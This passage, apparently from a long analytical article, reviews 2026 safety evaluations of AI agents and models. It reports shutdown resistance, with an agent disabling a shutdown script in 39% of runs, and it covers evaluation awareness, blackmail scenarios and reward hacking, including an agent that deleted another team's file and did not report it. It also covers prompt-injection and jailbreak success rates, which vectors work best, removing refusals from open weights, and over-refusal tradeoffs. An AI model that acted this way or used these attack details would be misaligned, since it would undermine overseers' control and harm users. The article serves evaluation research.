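Chance could not plausibly explain the drop from 39% to 2%, even if Fangcun ran each version only 100 times. With so few runs, though, the true rate after the drop could be as high as 7% rather than 2%.

V4.1 Flash may not have learned in training that people want to be able to stop an agent even when they haven't said so, and a sentence in the prompt may make up for this. The comparison with the older models fits this reading, since the progress on shutdown that Fangcun lists occurred under explicit instructions. DeepSeek may have trained the model to obey a stated rule about shutdown, but not to assume one when the prompt doesn't include it.

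Fangcun's researchers put more weight on a conflict between finishing the task and being cautious. They write that when a workflow stalls or the model gets a bare warning, "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". In the bare-warning test, the task is the only thing the model has been asked to do, and a shutdown would leave it unfinished. The incident with the other agent's program supports this view, because the model broke an explicit prohibition. If a missing default were the whole problem, the prohibition should have been enough. But this is one incident in a long task, and the model could have lost track of the prohibition, which may have been many thousands of tokens back.

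The scenario may account for some of the 39%. The agent can edit the shutdown script and receives a warning but no instruction, so the setup looks rather like a puzzle in which the script is the obstacle. The warning may also seem to have no clear source. Developers train agents to distrust instructions in tool output, and a stranger could easily disrupt an agent that stopped at every message announcing a shutdown. That could excuse continuing the work, but it is a much weaker excuse for disabling the shutdown script.

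*ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a design that removes part of this ambiguity. It takes recordings of agents working on ordinary tasks and inserts a shutdown request partway through, in six scenarios modelled on interruptions in real deployments. The agent can check a digital signature on the request to tell a genuine order from one planted by an attacker. The seven models tested include DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. One reason agents gave for not complying was that the task had priority. This matches Fangcun's interpretation, although the hint tests on R1 suggest that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

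Small changes to Fangcun's test could better distinguish the explanations. If the model resists in order to finish its task, it should resist less once the task is complete. If the cause is a missing default, the rate would be about the same whether or not the task is complete. If the rate instead varies widely with the wording of the warning, the scenario causes much of the resistance.

Even before that question is answered, operators should include the instruction, since it is only one sentence long and seems to prevent most of the failures. They should also put the shutdown mechanism where the agent's account has no permission to change it, because even a 2% failure rate means about 20 failures in every 1,000 shutdowns.

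### Coding agents that cause harm without an attacker

Writing down the rule works when the operator can foresee the danger. In *SABER*, Hu and colleagues tested coding agents in situations where the user has stated no such rule. Each of their 716 tasks puts a model in an isolated software project, complete with source code, configuration files and history, and gives it a reasonable request. The danger comes from one of three sources:

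- Malicious instructions are hidden in a project file or in the output of a tool. A safe agent treats them as data and doesn't act on them.
- There is no attacker, but some ways of doing the job are risky. To change the structure of a database, for example, the agent can make a targeted change or wipe the database and start again.
- The request is fine in general and dangerous in this project. Resetting a database is routine during development, but a note among the files may show that this one is in live use.

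A program records every command, its output and the resulting changes. A run counts as a violation if a command matches a harmful pattern defined for the task, or if the changes break a general rule, such as those against destroying files or leaking sensitive data. Hu and colleagues also record whether the agent completed the task, stopped for safety reasons or failed because it wasn't capable enough. An agent that couldn't do anything would look safe if they only counted violations.

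Even the best of the 13 models caused a harmful violation in more than 54% of runs, and the highest rate of safe completion was 31.0%. If both figures belong to the same model, about 15% of its runs did no harm but didn't complete the task properly.

These rates are a poor forecast of how often an agent will go wrong in ordinary programming, because every task contains a trap and the scoring is strict. A run counts as a violation even if the model only recommends the unsafe action, and pattern matching can flag commands that would have done little damage. Hu and colleagues also produced 261 of the 716 tasks by varying templates, so the tasks are not fully independent. A rate above 54% is still concerning for an agent with access to real data.

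The three sources of danger also need different remedies. A filter for planted instructions would not stop an agent from wiping a database on its own initiative. Requiring a person to approve irreversible commands would help with all three, provided the person knows what each command will do.

### Attacks by strangers and by users

Chen and colleagues deliberately attack the agent, which most of SABER's traps do not. Their platform simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, across 14 fields of work. It has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks and 2,806 are harmless tasks that show whether a secure agent is still useful.

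In an indirect attack, an outsider hijacks the agent, as in CAISI's tests, but here the outsider may also tamper with the agent's tools and skill files. In a direct attack, the user wants to do harm, for instance by having the agent act against other people. A separate program for each task then checks the simulated service to see whether, for example, an unauthorised payment went through or data left the company.

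An agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro in the OpenClaw framework carried out 59.6% of direct attacks, the highest rate. Agents built with Google's ADK were the most vulnerable to indirect attacks, at 55.7%. The most robust agent, Claude Code, still failed in more than 25% of cases. Chen and colleagues attribute V4 Pro's result to the model following instructions well but being worse at recognising a malicious purpose.

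The 59.6% attack success rate is for V4 Pro and OpenClaw together, because the framework adds its own instructions and defences. An automated program refined the attacks until they worked, and people then reviewed them, so a casual user who typed the first malicious request that came to mind would probably succeed less often. But the program refined the attacks against a stand-in agent, so an attacker who practised on V4 Pro itself might succeed more often.

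Instructions hidden in skill files or tool descriptions worked more often than instructions in emails and documents, as if the agents trusted their own skills and tools more. Communication services such as Gmail and calendars were more vulnerable than payment and shopping services. Agents also resisted requests for sexual content or weapons better than multi-step attempts to extract data. Refusal training for chat covers requests for such content, but to resist data extraction an agent must notice that information is ending up in the wrong place.

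Instructions in the prompt made attacks less successful but did not stop the more sophisticated ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents need controls outside the model, a position Dong shares. An explicit instruction prevented most of V4.1 Flash's resistance to shutdown, but nobody in that test was trying to persuade the model to disobey it.

### When the model suspects a test

Fangcun warns that V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated, so its behaviour may not reflect normal use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They usually detect it by having another language model search the reasoning trace for statements of suspicion, such as "this looks like a test". This method can miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in the trace.

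*SayDo* (2026), a safety test in which models control a robot, found suspicion in V4.1 Flash's reasoning in 39% of 660 episodes with a hazard and 31% of 660 harmless ones. Across sets of 110 episodes, the rate ranged from 9% to 61% with a hazard and from 4% to 80% without. Since the set with the 80% rate contained no hazard, something else about the set-up must have made the model suspicious, at least in that set. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model's awareness rate in one test will hold in another.

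The labelling method made less difference here. The figure rose from 39% to 42% with a revised prompt that also counted hedged suspicion, and was 40% when a different judge used that prompt, though on only 487 traces. These similar totals don't show that the judges agreed on individual traces.

The judges agreed much less in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a single-author report published through Anzen Research. Agarwal put K3 in scenarios where it could commit blackmail, leak information or cause a death. With reasoning on, one judge model found explicit awareness in 93 of 100 traces and another in 73. Agarwal read the same 100 traces and found it in all of them. The judges had seen only the first 6,000 characters of each trace, which explains at least part of the difference. Because Agarwal found awareness in every trace, this check shows how often the judges missed it but not how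 often they would report it where there was none.

K3's suspicion was often specific. Of the 100 traces, 53 named Anthropic and 42 used the phrase "agentic misalignment", the title of the published study that the scenarios come from. K3's training data probably included descriptions of the study. Fangcun designed only five of its 34 evaluations, so some of the others may have been familiar to V4.1 Flash too. New scenarios would reduce this problem until they also became public.

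Agarwal's figures, in per cent, only partly support the idea that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, which would mean that tests understate the danger. K3 ran here with reasoning off and without the provider's filter.

| Model and scenario | Stated that it was a test | Chose the harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, blackmail | 91 | 22 to 26 |
| Kimi K3, leaking | 36 | 0 |
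| Kimi K3, causing a death | 98 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 98 |

The contrast between V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits the assumption, but these models differ in many ways besides awareness. K3 committed no harmful acts in the scenario with the least awareness, and the most in one with 91% awareness. A model that treats a situation as fictional may be less restrained. Agarwal concludes that awareness is neither a warning sign nor a guarantee of good conduct.

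K3 chose blackmail in only 4% of runs with reasoning on and the provider's filter active. Agarwal changed the reasoning setting and the filter together, so it is unclear which change lowered the rate. K3 also gave just one response per scenario and had no tools, so the results show only what it said it would do.

A short calculation shows how much awareness could distort a result such as Fangcun's 39%. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, hₛ the rate of harmful behaviour in those runs and hₙ the rate in the others. The observed rate is then

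h = a·hₛ + (1 − a)·hₙ

V4.1 Flash disabled the software in 39% of the shutdown runs, but its rate when it doesn't suspect a test could be much higher or lower. Suppose it suspected a test in 40% of the runs, about as often as in *SayDo*. If it never disabled the software in those runs, it must have done so in 65% of the others, and the published figure would be far too low for normal use. If it treated the suspected tests as a game and disabled the software in 90% of them, the rate in the other runs would be only 5%.

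Fangcun could narrow this range by reporting the shutdown results separately for runs with and without stated suspicion, although the two groups may also differ in other ways. Open weights allow a more direct test. A researcher can stop a run just after the model writes that it is probably being tested, delete that sentence, let the model continue, and compare its actions with those in the unedited run. If the actions differ, the stated suspicion affected them. Matching actions wouldn't rule out that the model recognised the test, because everything that prompted the deleted sentence is still in place.

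## Whether open-weight models behave worse than closed ones

In Agarwal's scenarios, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the harmful act in 98% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. This comparison can't show whether open weights explain the gap, because the two models also differ in developer, training and age. Three projects published in 2026 compare many more models, but their rankings differ because the projects measure different kinds of behaviour and deal differently with the filters that providers run around closed models.

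### aiXamine and over-refusal

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 models. They grouped the tests into nine subjects, which include factual accuracy, secure code, privacy and resistance to jailbreaks. A model's score in each subject is the average of its test scores, and its overall score is the average of the nine:

overall = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9

One of the nine subjects is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program because of the word "kill". The table shows some of the results out of 100, and higher is better in every column.

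| Model | Weights | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 98.2 | 91.9 | 72.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 97.4 | 51.8 | 91.5 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | open | 85.6 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 48.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | open | 85.2 | 98.6 | 78.5 | 51.0 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 95.6 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 69.4 | 81.8 |
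| Claude 4.5 | closed | 97.0 | 98.5 | 82.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 97.5 | 51.4 | 94.4 | 91.1 | 78.0 |
| Grok 3 | closed | 94.0 | 47.4 | 94.4 | 67.4 | 73.6 |

Whether a model is open or closed is a poor predictor of its resistance to jailbreaks here. Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, the closed ones score from 47.4 to 98.5 for jailbreak resistance and the open-weight ones from 47.8 to 99.5. An open-weight model can therefore refuse as reliably as a closed one, but because these 20 were selected for their high overall scores, they don't show whether most open-weight models do.

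Models with similar overall scores can have very different strengths. Qwen3.5-27B resists jailbreaks better than any other model in the top 20 but scores below 50 on privacy, which covers leaking email addresses from training data and giving away personal details. R1 has almost the same overall score but nearly the opposite profile. Deniz and colleagues also reweighted the subjects for six kinds of user, such as hospitals and programmers. Among the top 15 models, 27% of the pairwise rankings reversed from one kind of user to another, and GPT-4o moved by as many as 13 places.

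Models that resist jailbreaks better tend to refuse more harmless requests, a tradeoff Deniz and colleagues call a "safety tax". The correlation between the two scores is weak, at −0.39, and accounts for only about 15% of the variation between models. Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 fits this pattern, scoring 99.3 on plain harmful requests and 67.2 on harmless ones, but GPT-5 does well on both.

Deniz and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as one of the judges for the plain harmful requests, so it graded some of its own answers, although they report that a second judge gave nearly the same scores. A more serious problem for the comparison is that they ran open-weight models on their own machines but reached closed ones through the providers' interfaces, with the filters left on. They list R1 as proprietary, so they presumably tested it through an interface too. Its score may partly reflect DeepSeek's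 filter, which people who download R1 don't get.

### How filters change a ranking

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis builds over-refusal into a single score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces a Safety Index made up of five evaluations. It covers only harms that almost everybody condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. For each type of harm, models receive harmful requests and harmless ones. The score combines the share of harmful requests refused, R, with the share of harmless requests answered, C, and gives more weight to refusals. The simplest average of this kind is

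score = wR + (1 − w)C, with w greater than ½

Without the second term, a model that refused everything would come first.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' interfaces, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers to simulate what a motivated attacker would face. CAISI made a similar choice when it tested GLM-5.2's refusals.

An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose w is ⅔. Open-weight model A refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. Without a filter, closed model B refuses 70% and answers 95%. B's provider adds a filter that stops 80% of the harmful requests B would have answered, along with 10% of the harmless ones.

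| System | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95 | 85.0 |
| B without its filter | 70 | 95 | 78.3 |
| B with its filter | 94 | 85.5 | 91.2 |

Model B ranks below model A when the weights are tested alone, and above it when the full products are tested. Both rankings are correct, but only the ranking by weights compares how well the two developers trained their models.

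In DeepSeek's own safety test, R1 without DeepSeek's filter did much worse than o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with the filter it did slightly better than both.

Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the model from refusals by the provider's interface, but this only partly shows how the model would behave alone. If a filter blocks 80 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 14 of the 20 that reach it, the model's own refusals cover 14% of all requests. Without the filter, it might have refused anywhere from 14 to 94 of the 100, because its response to the 80 blocked requests is unknown.

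Nvidia, which develops the open-weight Nemotron models, wrote the index's underlying list of risks with Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. That gives Nvidia some influence over which harms the index counts. But the index tests open-weight models without classifiers, which puts Nvidia's own models at a disadvantage against rivals that have them.

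### Gray Swan's tests of agents

Refusing harmful requests is only part of good behaviour in an agent. Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI systems, reports 17 benchmarks separately in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

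In one scenario from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The table gives Faisal's rates for this and the other scenarios.

| Model | Weights | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | 0.8 |
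| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 models | closed | 8.0 to 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 14.1 |
| Four open-weight models | open | 16.6 to 44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 62.8 |

The open-weight models cheated more than the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the two worst results came from other closed models. The rates are imprecise because they come from only 25 scenarios. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little.

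The open-weight models did worse against indirect prompt injection, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. iAfrica reports that, within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%. The figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

These figures are not the chance that one attack works. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the rate within 15 attempts would be

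1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

If attempts were independent, a rate of 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attempt, 64.7% to about 7%, and 2.3% to less than 0.2%. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures, but the conversion helps when comparing benchmarks. In Gray Swan's public attack competition of November 2026, which counts successes per attempt, Nemotron was again the easiest of 24 models to break, at 11.4%. Much of the gap between 11.4% and 94.3% comes from the difference in units.

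The tracker is weaker evidence about the gpt-oss, Qwen and DeepSeek families. iAfrica names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as makers of open-weight models with some of the worst reward-hacking rates, so at most one of the four open-weight models in that test can come from these families. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest. It pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to developers, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises safety training for companies that build open-weight models.

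### Open and closed models from the same developer

gpt-oss makes a better comparison because OpenAI also develops closed models, and it released GPT-5 in the same month. Google provides a second pair, since its Gemma models are open-weight and its Gemini models are closed. The next table takes both pairs from aiXamine.

| Subject | gpt-oss-120b (open) | GPT-5 (closed) | Gemma4-31B (open) | Gemini 3 (closed) |
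|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 98.2 | 95.6 | 97.4 | 93.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 91.9 | 90.2 | 73.6 | 70.3 |
| Harmless requests | 72.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 | 94.4 |
| Avoiding hallucination | 64.2 | 83.9 | 75.7 | 82.7 |
| Privacy | 76.9 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 65.1 |

In both the OpenAI and Google pairs, the open-weight model did slightly better on harmful requests and jailbreaks, even though only the closed model had its provider's filters. The difference between developers was much larger, with both OpenAI models resisting jailbreaks far better than either Google model. These results suggest that openness by itself does not lead to weak refusals.

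The open-weight models did worse on harmless requests and on hallucination. Model size probably explains much of the difference in hallucination, and OpenAI gave the same explanation for gpt-oss's errors on factual questions.

The extra refusals may have more to do with openness. A developer that can't add a filter or correct a model after release has a reason to train it more cautiously beforehand, and a model trained this way will refuse some harmless requests. OpenAI has not confirmed that this is why gpt-oss refuses so many. If it is, the decision to publish the weights led OpenAI to train the model in a way that made it safer but less useful.

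gpt-oss is therefore only a partial control. It differs from GPT-5 in size, and perhaps in training, as well as in release. It was also worse than o4-mini at putting a system message above a user's request, a weakness that matters more for agents than for refusals in a chat.

### Size, age and training method

Model size affects scores mainly among very small models. In aiXamine, Qwen3.5's overall score rises from 59.0 with 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 with 4 billion, but reaches only 76.3 with 27 billion. Its resistance to jailbreaks hardly changes between the 4-billion model (98.6) and the 122-billion one (99.2). Size alone is therefore unlikely to distort a comparison of refusals between a large closed model and a large open one, though it may distort a comparison of factual accuracy.

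A model's age matters more than whether its weights are open. R1 scored 51.8 on jailbreaks and GPT-5 scored 90.2 (higher is better), but GPT-5 came out seven months later. GPT-4o and Grok 3, two closed models closer to R1 in age, scored no better than R1. An age gap also weakens CAISI's 2025 report, which compared R1-0528 partly with GPT-5.

Reward hacking has also fallen quickly in newer closed models. Google's rate fell from 62.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0% and 19.5% with Gemini 4, and Anthropic's fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. The Google comparison may partly reflect model size, since Flash is its smaller, faster line. Still, the difference between these Google models is larger than the difference between the best and worst open-weight models in the test.

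A newer model can be less safe than its predecessor in some respects. Privacy scores fell by 21.7 points from OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-5, and by 6.8 points from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen3-14B. Deniz and colleagues found a decline in five of the seven model families they examined, including both open and closed ones. Whether open or closed models look better can therefore depend on which models are compared.

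Distilled models are a more direct test of the effect of training, because developers can start from the same open weights and end up with very different models. Deniz and colleagues compared DeepSeek's distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with versions that another developer, Cogito, made with a method called IDA. They tested the models on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, using sentences with small changes meant to confuse a model. In the worst case, R1 distillation reduced the score on these sentences from 56.9 to 2.6. IDA reduced Llama's score moderately and raised Qwen's.

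They attribute the collapse to DeepSeek's distillation, which trained the student model only on fixed examples and never on its own outputs. They argue that this made it overconfident and sensitive to small changes. This probably doesn't fully explain a score of 2.6, because the tasks offer only two or three possible answers, so guessing would get between a third and a half right. The distilled model may often have failed to give an answer in a form that the scoring program accepted. Both versions are open-weight, so the cause is the training either way. But the test measures classification, so the collapse doesn't show whether the distilled models refuse dangerous requests.

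Closed models also vary greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while jailbreaking xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. All four models are closed, so the difference must come from their developers' choices.

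### What openness changes regardless of training

The best argument that openness itself matters is that, as The Next Web points out, nobody can fix a model for every user once people have downloaded its weights. xAI and Google could do so when FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work on many different requests) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This argument does not depend on average scores.

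An attacker who runs the weights also avoids the provider's filters and can remove even well-trained refusals. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss, which scores higher than most closed models in aiXamine's refusal tests. Gray Swan claims in an advertisement that its own safety training is much harder to remove.

aiXamine and the Safety Index measure only the released checkpoint, so their scores are too favourable to open-weight models for anyone worried about skilled attackers. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He adds that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, while a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

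This argument is about people who want to cause harm, and it applies much less to a company that uses Qwen3.5 to answer customers' questions and has no reason to remove the model's refusals. Such a company can also add its own protection, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. A filter costs money to run and needs maintenance, so many hosts may not use one. Because each host makes that decision, two copies of the same weights can have quite different protection.

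### How much training can explain

For harm to the user, the evidence suggests that bad behaviour comes mainly from training. In aiXamine, the best and worst open-weight models differ by more than 50 points on jailbreaks, and the gap among closed models is just as wide. The open-weight models from OpenAI and Google refuse at least as well as those companies' closed ones. Both results would be unlikely if publishing the weights were the main cause of bad behaviour.

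Reward hacking is especially informative because missing filters explain it poorly. A filter for dangerous requests would not stop an agent from clearing a shared storage area, since the request is harmless. The low rates of reward hacking in GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 therefore probably come from how OpenAI and Anthropic trained them. Most developers of open-weight models do not seem to have matched that training yet, nor does xAI seem to have matched it with Grok 4.7.

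Prompt injection results are harder to interpret because some providers scan incoming documents for planted instructions, so a closed model's good result may be partly due to a filter. GLM-5.2 resisted every known attack in CAISI's test without a filter, which shows that training can provide strong protection, at least against attacks the developer could have anticipated. Nemotron's 94.3% shows that even a well-resourced company can release a model that is easy to hijack. Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says that someone who hosts a model wants to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in".

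To estimate the remaining gap fairly, evaluators would need to run open and closed models of similar age and size without filters, then add the same filter to each. Outsiders can already test open models this way by putting one filter around gpt-oss, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 and measuring both the harmful requests it stops and the harmless ones it blocks. Testing closed models would require their developers to switch off their own filters or let others do so.
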